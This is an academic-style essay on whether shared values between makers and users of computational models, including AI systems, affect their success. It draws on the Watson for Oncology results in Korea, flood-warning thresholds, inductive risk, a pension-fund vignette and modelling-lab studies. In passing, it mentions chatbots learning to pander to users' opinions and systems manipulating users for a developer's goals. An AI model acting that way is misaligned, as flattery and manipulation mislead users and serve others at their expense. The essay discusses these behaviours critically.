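# Shared values between the makers and users of models, and the problem of conflicting values across cultures

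## The claim and its terms

A computational model is a software representation of some part of the world that people build to describe it, predict it or make decisions about it. City planners use such models to forecast growth, investment firms to pick shares, and hospitals to choose treatments. Some researchers who study modelling think a model succeeds partly because its makers and users share values. If they are right, AI systems pose a problem, because people often use them in societies quite unlike the one where they were made.

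In an early example, starting in November 2016, doctors at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea entered the details of 69 patients with colorectal cancer into Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that sorts chemotherapy options into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended". IBM had trained the program on cases from a single American hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) reported that the doctors' own choice appeared under "Recommended" for only 46.4% of patients. Agreement rose to 87.0% when the "For consideration" options were also counted, and the doctors' choices fitted the American treatment guidelines 97.1% of the time. So the doctors and the program were mostly choosing from the same options but ranking them differently. The doctors could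 not check how the program ranked the options, because IBM keeps the scoring method confidential.

Some of that ranking involves values. For patients over 70, Watson did not recommend oxaliplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, because it can damage the nerves. Trials can measure how often the damage happens, but they can't settle whether a particular patient should risk it for a better chance against the cancer. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, uses Watson to argue that fixed and hidden value judgements in such a program push medicine back towards paternalism, and that medical AI should adjust to each patient's goals.

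Part of the gap, however, came from cost and insurance coverage rather than a clash of values. In some cases of advanced rectal cancer, Watson and the Korean doctors both favoured the drug regorafenib, but patients got something else because regorafenib was expensive and the national insurance did not cover it. Kim and colleagues also point out that agreement between a program and a team of doctors does not measure whether patients live longer. Their figures show that the two rankings differed, but not which was better.

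### The people around a model

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) quotes an international standard that defines a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something. The claim about shared values concerns computational models and four groups of people. *Value Conflicts in Computational Modeling* (Fleischmann and Wallace, 2010) distinguishes clients, who commission models; modellers, who develop them; users, who work with them; and the many other members of society affected by their output. In the Korean case, IBM was the modeller, the doctors were the users, the patients were the affected people, and the hospital was roughly the client.

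The modeller of an AI system is usually called its "builder", and a system may have more than one. Sun and colleagues distinguish an AI model (the trained parameters and their architecture) from an AI system, which adds an interface and other components. They describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court did not blame the maker of the underlying model, because it found that the added components had drawn out the behaviour. Both organisations had shaped what users saw, and their priorities may have differed.

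The same person can also fill both roles, as when someone asks a chatbot about their own chest pain and is affected by the answer. When the roles are separate, the builder and user can agree with each other and still leave out the person affected. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning call people who are affected by a system but don't use it "indirect stakeholders". Their example is computerised medical records, which designers often built for insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses with too little regard for patients' privacy.

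### Values, and what it is to share them

Friedman and colleagues define a value as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which includes morning tea as well as justice. This definition is too loose for testing a claim about models, because nearly everyone considers nearly all the usual values important. People differ more in what they would give up for each one. For this claim, a value is therefore something that a person or group considers important and would give up other things for.

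Defined like this, values show up in choices, and researchers can estimate them. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible options each. In one of them a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient against the patient's will or discharge them. Each option promotes (+1), violates (−1) or leaves alone (0) each of four values: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Subtracting the second option's score from the first option's gives a difference $\Delta_v$ for every value $v$. If $p$ is the proportion of times that somebody picks the first option, the method looks for the weights $w_v$ that best fit

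$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v\,\Delta_v$$

across all 50 cases, and then rescales the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Somebody who keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, whatever it costs on the other counts, ends up with a large share for autonomy.

The researchers put the dilemmas to 25 physicians in the United States and to 12 language models (AI systems that learn from text and produce it, like those behind chatbots). As a group, the physicians gave autonomy 43.7% of the weight. Four of the models gave it between 6.1% and 12.8%. The other eight differed from the group of physicians no more than most individual physicians did. These percentages are uncertain, because when other physicians rescored the options, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value. The order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed fairly similar.

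The study also found disagreement among physicians, which complicates any talk of "the users' values". In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option was chosen by more than 70% of the physicians, whereas most models gave nearly the same answer every time. A model that always answers one way can match some members of an evenly divided profession, or the average, but not the profession as a whole.

Shared values here means that a model's makers and users agree on the values that bear on the model's task, even if they disagree about other things. A smuggler and a coastguard can rely on the same tide table because both need only that its makers care about getting the tides right. Most disputes about models arise where the task forces a trade-off, as choosing a cancer drug does.

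### Agreement between people is not AI alignment

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that "alignment" has many definitions, some of them incompatible, but that much current research uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Alignment in this sense is a relation between a machine and the intentions of its creators or operators. It differs from shared values, which are a relation between people, and either can exist without the other.

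Suppose a company wants its medical chatbot to put survival ahead of comfort, and the chatbot does so. It is aligned in the working sense, but a patient who would rather have six good months than twelve bad ones still faces a system with somebody else's priorities. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long study from 2024, treats alignment as a relation among the AI system, the user, the developer and society, any of which the technology may serve at another's expense. One failure it lists is the developer gaining at the user's expense, for instance when a system manipulates the user to further the developer's goals. Such a system could still count as aligned under the narrower, working definition.

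Training can go wrong even when builder and user both want honest answers, because a chatbot that learns from users' approval may learn to pander to their opinions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats that as a failure to specify what people want. It treats disagreement among people separately, as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", though one for which there are principled ways of balancing views, such as voting. Better engineering could in principle cure the pandering, but it would not help the patient who wants the six good months.

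### Three strengths of the claim

Kenneth Fleischmann and William Wallace studied the question in modelling laboratories. They interviewed modellers at a corporate, an academic and a government laboratory, and Fleischmann, Wallace and Grimes (2011), in *Computational Modeling and Human Values*, added surveys at the same three kinds of site. Fleischmann and Wallace make the modest claim that conflicts of values "influence the success" of modelling and of the resulting models. This is easily mistaken for a much stronger claim, so it helps to distinguish three versions.

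- **Shared values help.** Other things being equal, a model is more likely to succeed when its builders and users agree on the values that bear on the task.
- **Shared values are necessary.** No model succeeds without that agreement.
- **Shared values are sufficient.** Where there is agreement, the model succeeds.

"Success" may mean that people use the model, that its output is accurate, that it is fit for its purpose, or that it benefits the people it affects. The claim may well be true if success means use but false if it means accuracy.

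Hardly anyone could defend sufficiency. A builder and a user who agree about everything can still be working with bad data. Richard Mason, a scholar of information ethics, gave modellers two duties, which Fleischmann and Wallace (2005), in *A Covenant with Transparency*, take over: a model must be faithful to reality, and it must be faithful to the values of the client. The second duty would make the first redundant if shared values were enough. (Mason's duty runs to the client. Fleischmann and Wallace want users, too, to be able to see a model's values and compare them with their own.)

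The interesting version of the claim is that shared values are necessary, because a single clear counterexample would refute it. Friedman and colleagues describe a promising candidate, UrbanSim, which simulates how cities grow over twenty years or more. Its designers knew that some users would want open land preserved and others would want space for business. They committed themselves to fairness, accountability and democracy, and otherwise tried not to favour anyone's idea of a good city. Users pick the indicators that matter to them, such as how many acres of rural land a policy would open to building. If people on both sides of a planning dispute came to rely on UrbanSim, they would be using a model successfully even though its makers need not share their views on the dispute.

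Someone who thinks shared values are necessary can reasonably answer that those users do share a value with the designers, namely the wish for a fair procedure. But after any success, one can find some value, if it is stated generally enough, that everyone involved had in common, and a claim that can always be defended this way predicts nothing. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to name the values that must match, and do so before anyone knows whether the model succeeded. UrbanSim doesn't settle the point, since Friedman and colleagues mainly describe its design and aims, not whether rival groups went on to trust the results.

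The version that says shared values help is the most modest and the hardest to refute. Testing it requires comparing similar models on similar tasks where builders and users agree to different degrees. It would be false if agreement made no difference or did harm, for example because builders and users with the same outlook overlook the same mistakes.

### The argument about AI

Applied to AI systems, the claim becomes one step in a longer argument.

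1. A model carries its makers' values.
2. A model succeeds only if its users share or accept those values.
3. AI systems are models in this sense.
4. Across sociopolitical boundaries (between societies that differ in culture, law or political system) users' values often differ from the builders' values, or the builders do not know them.

Therefore AI systems that people use across those boundaries will often fail, unless somebody does something about values.

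People who study quite different kinds of models support the first premise. Fleischmann and Wallace (2009), in *Ensuring Transparency in Computational Modeling*, argue that models are only as good as their inputs and assumptions, and they include among these the values of the people who build and use the models. Erica Thompson, who wrote a book on mathematical modelling, calls models "subjective versions of reality" in an interview with Tarran (2023), *How to ‘Escape from Model Land’*. It would count against the premise if teams with opposed values, given the same task and data, were shown to build models that behave alike.

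The second premise is the necessary version of the claim, weakened by the words "or accept". It would be false if users knowingly rejected the values in a model and the model still succeeded. A loan officer who dislikes the bank's appetite for risk may still apply its scoring model every day because the job requires it. If use alone counts as acceptance, the premise is true by definition wherever success means use. Acceptance has to involve something more, such as willingness to keep using the model when other tools are available.

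A serious objection to the third premise is that AI systems may not represent anything, in which case findings about pension and traffic models may not carry over to them. Sun and colleagues observe that the word "model" comes from the idea of representing something, and that current language models "are not obviously models of anything in the traditional sense". The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many regulators borrow, described AI models in 2022 as representations of a system's environment, but by 2024 it instead described a model as a core component that turns inputs into outputs.

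The objection is weaker than it looks. A language model fresh from its first round of training is a model of the text it learned from. Further training makes it a less accurate model of that text and a more useful assistant, so Sun and colleagues suggest that if it is a model of anything, it is an imprecise model of "the perfect AI assistant". Because somebody has to decide what a perfect assistant would do, such a model depends on its makers' values at least as heavily as a model of traffic does. This difference from ordinary models therefore does little to exempt AI systems from the argument. The remaining doubt is that interviews with people who built models for one purpose and a known client may be poor evidence about a chatbot that does thousands of things for strangers.

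The fourth premise would fail if people in different societies wanted much the same behaviour from AI on the tasks they actually give it, however much they differ on religion or politics. It also combines differing values with builders' ignorance of users' values. The second premise predicts failure where values differ, but not where the builders merely don't know the users' values, because the values might still match. Ignorance leads to frequent failure only if chance matches are rare, which is a further claim about how much people vary.

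The strength of the conclusion depends mostly on the second premise. If shared values are necessary for success, AI systems that cross these boundaries will often fail outright. If shared values only help, it follows at most that these systems will tend to do worse, by a little or a lot, than they would among users who shared their builders' values.

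## How a model comes to carry its makers' values

The argument about AI starts from the premise that a model carries its makers' values. If values are defined broadly enough, this is true by definition. *'Managing values' in health economics modelling* (Harvard and Winsberg, 2024) takes its definition of values from decision theory, where every decision follows from what someone believes and which outcomes they prefer. On that definition, every modelling decision involves values, so no finding could count against the premise.

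*Implementations, interpretative malleability, value-ladenness and the moral significance of agent-based social simulations* (David, 2023) takes a more demanding test from earlier work by Kraemer and colleagues. An algorithm contains an essential value judgement if designers with different values but the same purpose would, all else being equal, have rational reasons to design it differently. Two programmers who disagree about everything in politics have no such reason when they write a program to sort numbers. Some software therefore does not carry its makers' values, and it remains to be seen whether the same is true of models that people use for decisions.

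### A flood model, choice by choice

When a team builds a model to help a town deal with floods, someone has to decide whether it should calculate property damage, deaths, or days without a hospital. Winsberg and Harvard (2024), in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, call the outcomes that modellers most want to know the "end points" of a model, and they think it fairly obvious that values guide the choice. For example, people who care especially about American farming will want a climate model that projects rainfall in North America.

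The team also has to leave things out, and omissions are harder to interpret. Ordinary climate models omit the economic cost of cutting emissions, but Winsberg and Harvard don't conclude that climate scientists think the cost unimportant, because the scientists expect policymakers to get those figures elsewhere. But officials who base a decision on one model alone give no weight to whatever it omits. A lack of good data only partly excuses an omission, since modellers can use a rough estimate or decline to build the model.

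The makers next choose which quantity the model should maximise or minimise. Suppose the town can afford to protect only one of two streets. One has 10 homes worth 1 million each, and the other has 60 homes worth 100,000 each. Minimising financial damage means protecting the first street, where 10 million is at stake rather than 6 million, but minimising the number of flooded households means protecting the second.

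In *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, Fish and Stark (2021) describe how machine learning practitioners typically start with a generic type of model and add a measure of success, such as accuracy or profit, as a proxy for what people want. Modellers often pick the proxy because it is easier to write down mathematically. A model's conclusions can depend only on the information inside it, so an effect that nobody represented can't influence them. Fish and Stark therefore ask modellers to represent the effects known to matter morally or deal with them in some other way, a requirement they call "value legibility".

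Weights are another route. When a cost lies in the future, economists usually shrink it by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, so that damage $D$ after $n$ years, at a rate $r$, counts today as

$$\frac{D}{(1+r)^n}.$$

Damage of 1 million in 100 years counts as about 370,000 today if discounted at 1% a year, and as about 7,600 at 5%. A wall that would prevent the damage and costs 100,000 is therefore worth building at 1% but not at 5%. The choice of rate depends partly on facts, such as what the money could earn elsewhere, and partly on a judgement about how much the people of the next century count. Hydrologists have no special expertise in that judgement.

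Finally, the team has to decide how likely a flood must be before the model issues a warning. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm (lost wages, a needless evacuation) and $M$ the cost of a missed flood, meaning the harm that a warning would have prevented. If the probability of a flood is $p$, staying silent has an expected cost of $pM$ and warning has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. Warning is the better choice when $pM$ is larger than $(1-p)F$, which is the same as

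$$p > t = \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

A town that thinks a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm should warn above $t = 0.10$, while a town that thinks it is 3 times as bad should wait until 0.25. If both receive a forecast of 0.15, only the first should sound the siren. The two towns can agree about the river, the number of houses at risk and the price of an evacuation, and still differ over how much they mind each kind of mistake. Designers working for them would have good reasons to set different thresholds, so the threshold meets David's test.

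Modellers can make these choices without meaning to, by copying the discount rate from the last project or leaving the software's settings alone. Classification software commonly uses a threshold of 0.5, and putting $t = 0.5$ into the formula gives $M = F$. A team that keeps this default has built a model that treats a missed flood as no worse than a false alarm, a view that hardly anyone holds.

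### Could modellers report only the facts?

The team could avoid choosing a threshold by publishing the figure of 0.15 and letting each town decide. That would fit the value-free ideal of science, on which moral and political values may influence what scientists study and what people do with the results, but should not influence whether scientists judge that the evidence supports a claim. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* connects this ideal with the brutal cultural differences of the 1930s and 1940s. Philosophers who wanted to hold science above those differences distinguished how an idea is discovered from how it is justified, and held that only reason and evidence should justify it.

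Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values get into justification too. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. The judgement is easy to overlook because statisticians have turned it into a convention. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a false positive in about one in twenty tests where there is no real effect.

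The same reasoning applies to conclusions about what AI can do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers a challenge in which researchers tried to predict people's life outcomes, and the models scored poorly. Policymakers who wrongly conclude that life outcomes are hard to predict may give people less effective help, while those who wrongly conclude that they are easy to predict may waste public money and harm the people they meant to help. How much evidence to ask for depends partly on which error seems worse.

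Richard Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, he imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch either safe or unsafe is bound to serve one of them badly. If the scientist instead gives both the probability that it is safe, each can decide according to what is at stake.

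Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.15 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.15, and so has still made a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. Rudner's objection seems logically weak to me only if a person can be 15% confident of a flood without first accepting a separate claim about their own confidence, and it seems to me that they can.

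A more practical version of the rejoinder is stronger. The evidence doesn't settle every choice that goes into a model's forecast. Suppose the team has two respectable rainfall records, and one leads to a forecast of 0.08 while the other leads to 0.15. The town that warns above 0.10 will issue a warning only if the team picks the wetter record. Reporting a probability lets the town set its own threshold, but whether it warns still depends on the team's choice of record.

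Winsberg and Harvard describe how a modeller's values could bear on it. Let $U_1$ be the value somebody places on an overestimate and $U_2$ the value they place on an underestimate. If one record has a probability $P_1$ of giving an overestimate and the other a probability $P_2$, that person should prefer the first record when

$$U_1P_1 + U_2(1-P_1) > U_1P_2 + U_2(1-P_2),$$

which simplifies to $(U_1-U_2)(P_1-P_2) > 0$. In other words, people who mind underestimates more should choose whichever record is likelier to overestimate. The formula is crude, since it ignores how large the errors are.

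A defender of Jeffrey can say that the team should report both forecasts or combine them into one. That is reasonable advice with two rainfall records, but it gets harder to follow as the uncertain choices multiply. Winsberg and Harvard's main example is CovidSim, the Imperial College London model that in March 2020 projected deaths and demand for hospital beds under various restrictions. It had some 900 parameters (fixed numbers that modellers feed in). One of them raised people's risk of infection at home by 25% when they kept their distance from others elsewhere, and no data favoured 25% over 35%. Nobody could give a probability for every possible value of every parameter, let alone say how bad each resulting error would be.

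It is risky to infer modellers' values from their choices. The Imperial team based its death rates on data from Hubei province in China rather than from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship on which every passenger had been tested. The Hubei figures implied that 2.9% of infected people on the ship would die, whereas 1.4% did. Winsberg and Harvard point out that the more someone minds a Covid death, and the less they mind the harm of restrictions, the more they will lean towards the Hubei data. But the ship carried few middle-aged people, while the Hubei data covered every age group, so a team that cared only about accuracy might have made the same choice.

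Philosophers still disagree about inductive risk. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, arguing that they can't avoid value judgements in practice. *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* argues that Rudner's defenders have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Isaac Levi, who held that deciding how to act presupposes value judgements but deciding what to believe does not.

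The premise about models can hold whether or not Jeffrey is right. If he is right, makers can let users set the threshold, but they still choose the end points, what to leave out and which quantity to optimise. In many systems, the makers set the threshold anyway. Watson for Oncology showed the Korean doctors a list of treatments under "Recommended" with the scoring hidden, so IBM had already decided how good a treatment had to be to be recommended.

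### An asthma model in Canada

Harvard and Winsberg follow these choices through a health economics project. The Lifetime Exposures and Asthma Outcomes Projection, or LEAP, simulates a population to help Canadian officials decide how to spend money on asthma. The project's team is using it to estimate whether HEPA filters, which remove fine particles from indoor air, are worth their cost over 16 years.

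Studying filters directs attention away from other measures, such as programmes to reduce unnecessary antibiotics. Some people may also object to helping Canadians live with smoke when governments could address the causes of climate change. The team then has to choose an estimate of how well the filters work and decide how severe future wildfires will be, which current climate models can't adequately predict. Assuming severe fires guards against underestimating the harm from smoke. But officials may also take it to mean that fires are beyond their control, even though the way they manage the land makes a real difference.

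Douglas proposes that in such cases values may help scientists decide how much uncertainty to tolerate (an indirect role) but must not be a reason for reaching a particular conclusion (a direct role). Harvard and Winsberg doubt that anyone can apply this rule reliably. If the LEAP team assumes catastrophic fires, one observer may see sensible caution and another may see a team that wants filters to look good. Observers would more readily suspect bias if a filter manufacturer were paying for the work, even though the model would be identical.

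The team has tried opening some of its choices to outsiders. Harvard, Carter and colleagues (2025) report in *The ‘Values in Modelling’ Framework for Patient and Public Involvement* that the team invited four people with asthma and a government specialist in air quality, who left early, to help with the model. They took part in five decisions, the first being how to project wildfire smoke. Only one of the two sources of past pollution data could separate wildfire smoke from other particles. The participants asked how well the sources agreed. The correlation was 0.72, which left room for doubt about relying on either. The facilitator then raised the possibility of an additional analysis that would depend less on the source that identifies wildfire smoke, and the participants all said the team should do it if feasible. Harvard and colleagues count this as a result of involving them.

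The change to the method was real, but it is not a clear example of a clash of values. The participants were asking whether two sets of measurements agreed, and a careful statistician with no view on climate policy might have asked the same question. The case is better evidence that modellers have choices to make than that their values determine those choices.

LEAP is probably not unusual in leaving that room. *Social, ethical, and other value judgments in health economics modelling* (2020) draws on interviews with 22 professionals in British Columbia. It found that social values influenced early decisions about models, their assumptions, trade-offs between desirable features, and standards of evidence. The interviewees knew the work firsthand, but interviews can't show how different a model would have been if other people had built it.

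### Unnoticed values and idle choices

Makers choose some of a model's value judgements knowingly. A flood service that debates how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and then sets its threshold at 0.10, can defend the number or change it. Makers build in other judgements without noticing. A team may minimise property damage simply because it has good data on house prices, and never realise that its model favours streets with expensive houses, though its members might be appalled to find out. Language models also pick up values unnoticed from the text they learn from.

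Even a deliberate effort to build a value into a model can fail. Fish and Stark observe that models designed to be fair often fail their own criteria for fairness in everyday use, and that a definition of fairness suited to one setting may not suit another. They want modellers to keep checking whether the mathematics still matches the value as people in each setting understand it, a match they call "value fidelity".

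Models that people use for decisions generally contain value judgements, but these are not always their makers' values. The makers may never have thought about them, or may reject them. This complicates any test of whether shared values matter, because asking makers and users what they care about can miss a conflict between their values and the model's. For example, a maker and a user may both want to protect as many families as possible, while the model may still direct protection to the 10 expensive houses.

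Many choices, however, make no difference to anybody. Modellers can look for them with a sensitivity analysis, in which they vary the inputs and see how much the output changes. In *Five lessons to improve how models serve society*, Saltelli considers this critical to a model's quality. Winsberg and Harvard report that Edeling and colleagues analysed CovidSim this way in November 2020. They found that the output was most sensitive to 19 of the model's 940 parameters, and that three accounted for almost two-thirds of the differences in results: how long an infected person takes to become infectious, how well social distancing works, and how soon infected people isolate. The people who set most of the other parameters probably imposed very little on anyone.

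For users, the size of a change in the output matters less than whether it would lead them to act differently. Suppose the flood team can choose between two equally good formulas for river flow, and the choice moves the forecast from 0.15 to 0.18. The towns with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25 get the same advice either way. Then a third town adopts the model, and its people think a missed flood is 5 times as bad as a false alarm. Their threshold is about 0.17, so whether they get a warning depends on a choice of formula that the team had no reason to consider carefully.

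## Whose values have to match

Each town in the flood example could set its own threshold because the town using the forecast was also the one that would flood. With most models, different people fill those roles. A modeller, a client, a user and the people affected make six pairs, and the claim that modeller and user should share values is about only one of them. Agreement within one pair can also harm people outside it.

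### Rosemary's pension fund

In *A Covenant with Transparency*, Fleischmann and Wallace explore this through Rosemary, a fictional fund manager whose story comes from a 1994 workshop on ethics in modelling. She has managed pension accounts for ten years and now looks after a large carmaker's fund. A year ago, the investment company she works for bought an expert system, a program that uses weekly economic indicators to recommend what to do with the fund. This week every indicator she trusts points to a long fall in share prices, so she wants to hold fewer shares, but the system recommends raising shares to 90% of the fund. She rechecks her figures and gets the same answer. Because she can't see the system's reasoning, she can't tell whether it is better than her own or the program is broken.

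The employer is the client here, Rosemary is the user, and the pensioners are the affected people. Four things can happen.

| | Share prices rise | Share prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosemary follows the system** | The fund gains, but she looks like a mere operator | Pensions may shrink, and she looks incompetent |
| **Rosemary overrules the system** | The fund misses the gain, and she may lose her job | The fund avoids the loss, but she may look like a gambler who got lucky |

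If Rosemary follows the system and share prices rise, the pensioners and the employer both do well. The system still may not reflect their values, since a retired car worker might never have agreed to put 90% of the fund in shares. If prices fall, that same investment in shares cuts the pensioners' income, and Rosemary takes the blame for a level of risk she didn't choose. If she overrules the system and prices fall, her judgement protects the pensioners and the system has helped nobody. If she overrules it and prices rise, the pensioners would have done better under the system.

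The threat to her job can distort her decision. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that prices will fall. Following the system would cost the pensioners 20 million if prices fell, and overruling it would cost them 10 million in missed gains if prices rose. Their expected loss is 12 million if she follows it and 4 million if she overrules it, so for their sake she should overrule it. But her employer might blame her five times as much for wrongly overruling the system as for wrongly following it. Her expected blame is then 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for following and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for overruling, so a manager who wants to keep her job will follow the system. The company would then be using a model every week that its user distrusts and that works against the pensioners. If a model counts as successful whenever it is used, and the client can punish users who disagree, it can succeed without the user's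 agreement.

Rosemary can't even tell whether she and the system disagree about values. Fleischmann and Wallace suggest that it may favour extreme risks, which she probably doesn't. But it may simply have a more hopeful forecast. A textbook formula for the share of a fund to hold in stocks is

$$s = \frac{m}{\gamma\,\sigma^2},$$

where $m$ is the extra yearly return that the investor expects from stocks over safe assets, $\sigma$ measures how much that return swings from year to year, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the investor dislikes risk. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the formula gives 90% for a cautious investor ($\gamma = 2$) who expects an extra 7.2%. It also gives 90% for a bolder investor ($\gamma = 1$) who expects only 3.6%. Anyone who sees just the recommendation can't tell which of these they are looking at. A dispute about $m$ calls for better evidence about the economy, while a dispute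 about $\gamma$ is about how much risk somebody ought to bear.

The pensioners are most entitled to decide that, because the income at stake is theirs, but they deal only with the investment company and never meet the modellers. Even if the modellers and Rosemary agreed on $\gamma$, so that the builder and the user shared values in the sense of the claim, the fund could still be taking more risk than its pensioners would accept.

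### What modellers report

Fleischmann and Wallace studied modellers first at the corporate laboratory, then at the academic and government ones. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the work, and its summary of the project at the first site describes a plan to combine questionnaires, interviews, focus groups and direct observation. One hypothesis was that the values embedded in a model "partially, but not fully" determine whether it succeeds. This prediction is cautious, since it would be false only if values made no difference or explained everything. It also concerns the values in the model, not whether two groups of people agree. According to a later NSF summary, one finding from the corporate laboratory was that values help to shape the success of models as products.

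Fleischmann and Wallace used interviews from all three laboratories to identify three conflicts that affect modelling. The first is between timeliness and completeness, since a thorough model of an epidemic is of little use if it arrives after the peak. The second is between innovation and reliability, because a new method might do better than the old one but nobody yet knows how it fails. The third is between honesty and obedience, which a modeller faces when a manager wants a more optimistic figure than the data support.

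In related work, people often seem to carry out decisions they disagree with. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich, 2019) describes a survey by Szekely of 1,076 IT professionals in Hungary and the Netherlands. Most said they would voice their disagreement with a decision about privacy but carry it out anyway. Bednar and colleagues also interviewed six senior engineers and found that they felt little responsibility for privacy and little control over it. If modellers behave similarly, a questionnaire about their personal values may be a poor guide to the values in their models, which may reflect their employer's values instead.

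Fleischmann and Wallace also name three conflicts between groups that affect how well the finished model performs: modellers against their own organisation, modellers against clients, and clients against users. Rosemary's trouble with her employer is of the last kind. The list isn't meant to be complete, but surprisingly, it leaves out conflicts between modellers and users, the pair that the claim about shared values is usually taken to be about. It also leaves out the people affected by the model. That may be because the interviewees were modellers, who would hear about a dispute with a client long before they heard from an affected person such as a pensioner.

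*Ensuring Transparency in Computational Modeling* includes an interview from the corporate laboratory that shows how agreement with one group can mean conflict with another. A modeller described dealmakers inside the company who wanted a "complete black box", because they could earn more commission if nobody else understood the pricing. The company wanted the price to be right. The modeller, who disliked black boxes and thought the dealmakers overpaid, took the company's side, and the transparent model was a financial success. The modeller and the client company shared a value, and the model did well partly because it frustrated people who didn't share it. If the dealmakers had to work with the model, this case is a counterexample to the view that a model needs its users' agreement to succeed.

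Modellers' values also differ between workplaces. Fleischmann and colleagues compared the three laboratories and found statistically significant differences in how modellers assessed their own values. Those at the academic laboratory cared more about creativity and less about values related to conformity. A client who moves a project from a government laboratory to a university may therefore get modellers with different priorities. But the study included only one laboratory of each type, so it can't separate the effect of being a university from the peculiarities of that laboratory, and the researchers say more sites are needed before anyone can generalise. The study also compared modellers only with other modellers, so it doesn't show how close their values were to those of their users.

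A profession could try to reduce such differences with a code of ethics, which *The Societal Responsibilities of Computational Modelers* (Fleischmann, Hui and Wallace, 2017) discusses. Some modellers want one. Bednar and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier study from the same research programme who said that models "need to be grounded in a code of ethics". *A Covenant with Transparency* had already pointed out that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing, set out modellers' duties to clients, users and the public but gave outsiders no adequate way to check whether modellers were meeting them. Rosemary could learn from a code what the builders promised, but the 90% she sees would still be unexplained.

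These studies are decent evidence that modellers run into conflicts of values and believe the conflicts matter, but much weaker evidence that agreement on values makes models succeed. The paper on transparency is based on 14 interviews at one company, with participants who chose to take part and, by the paper's own account, don't represent modellers in general. Its success stories come from the modellers, who had reasons to credit their own principles. One attributed part of a project's success to a personal commitment to openness. That may be right, but the users might have credited the price or a helpful support desk.

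None of the studies varied how far modellers and users agreed and then compared the results, so it is hard to separate the effect of shared values from the effects of other things that go with them. In *Values in Computational Models Revalued*, Moody and Gerrits (2015) examined six models used in policy-making, and their conclusions concern the number of parties, the trust that already existed, and the role of the model's designer. People who already trust each other may find it easier both to agree on values and to accept a model.

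### Asking the clients too

A much older study comes closer to the comparison that is needed. American transport planners had spent somewhere between $200 million and $400 million on models over twenty years, with few lasting applications to show for it. Drake (1973), in *The Backgrounds and Value Systems of Transportation Modeling Project Participants*, set out to learn why. Drake studied 25 projects in the United States and Europe, and got full answers from both the client and the modellers in 15 of them. Success meant how useful the client found the model, on a scale from 0 to 10. The equation that best summarised the results was

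$$U = -2.83 + 1.63R + 0.96B - 0.38C,$$

where $U$ is usefulness, $R$ is how clearly the participants recognised who was the decision maker and who was the analyst, $B$ is how similar their backgrounds were, and $C$ is the complexity of the project. All three were also scored out of 10. Between two projects that were otherwise alike, one extra point of similarity went with about one extra point of usefulness.

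The equation accounts for 71% of the variation in usefulness, but three factors can fit 15 projects fairly well by chance. The standard correction for the number of factors lowers the figure to about 64%, and even that doesn't allow for Drake having picked these three from about a dozen candidates. A client who was pleased with the result may also have remembered the modeller as like-minded.

A bigger problem for the claim is that $B$ measures backgrounds rather than values. In one question, participants placed the decision maker and the project director somewhere between "complete contrast" and "virtually identical". Drake thought that values mattered as well, but the evidence for this comes from stories about individual projects. The most successful project was a model for loading container ships. The shipping executives had been to sea, and the professor who directed the modelling had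 spent 20 years at sea. The professor knew at once what worried them, including where to put the computer to avoid trouble with the workforce. In the least successful project, Drake found that the modellers and a group of government clients had misunderstood each other for nine months. A chance question then revealed how far apart they were, and the project was cancelled.

Drake's explanation for such failures mixes differences in values with misunderstanding. To a modeller, a transport "service" meant moving people or goods from A to B, usually as cheaply as possible. To a businessman, it also meant reliability, prestige, favours and friendship. The two sides partly valued different things, but they also used one word in two senses, which a good interpreter could sort out. Drake recommended hiring a coordinator to do this. The equation also supports the importance of understanding, since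 clarity about roles had a larger coefficient than similarity. The professor may have succeeded by knowing what the executives cared about, whether or not the professor shared their values.

Drake also proposed that firms bidding for modelling work should submit their staff's scores on a standard 45-question test of values, so that clients could avoid bad matches. The test referred to the US Supreme Court, the *New York Times* and Abraham Lincoln, and Drake doubted that it would work for Europeans.

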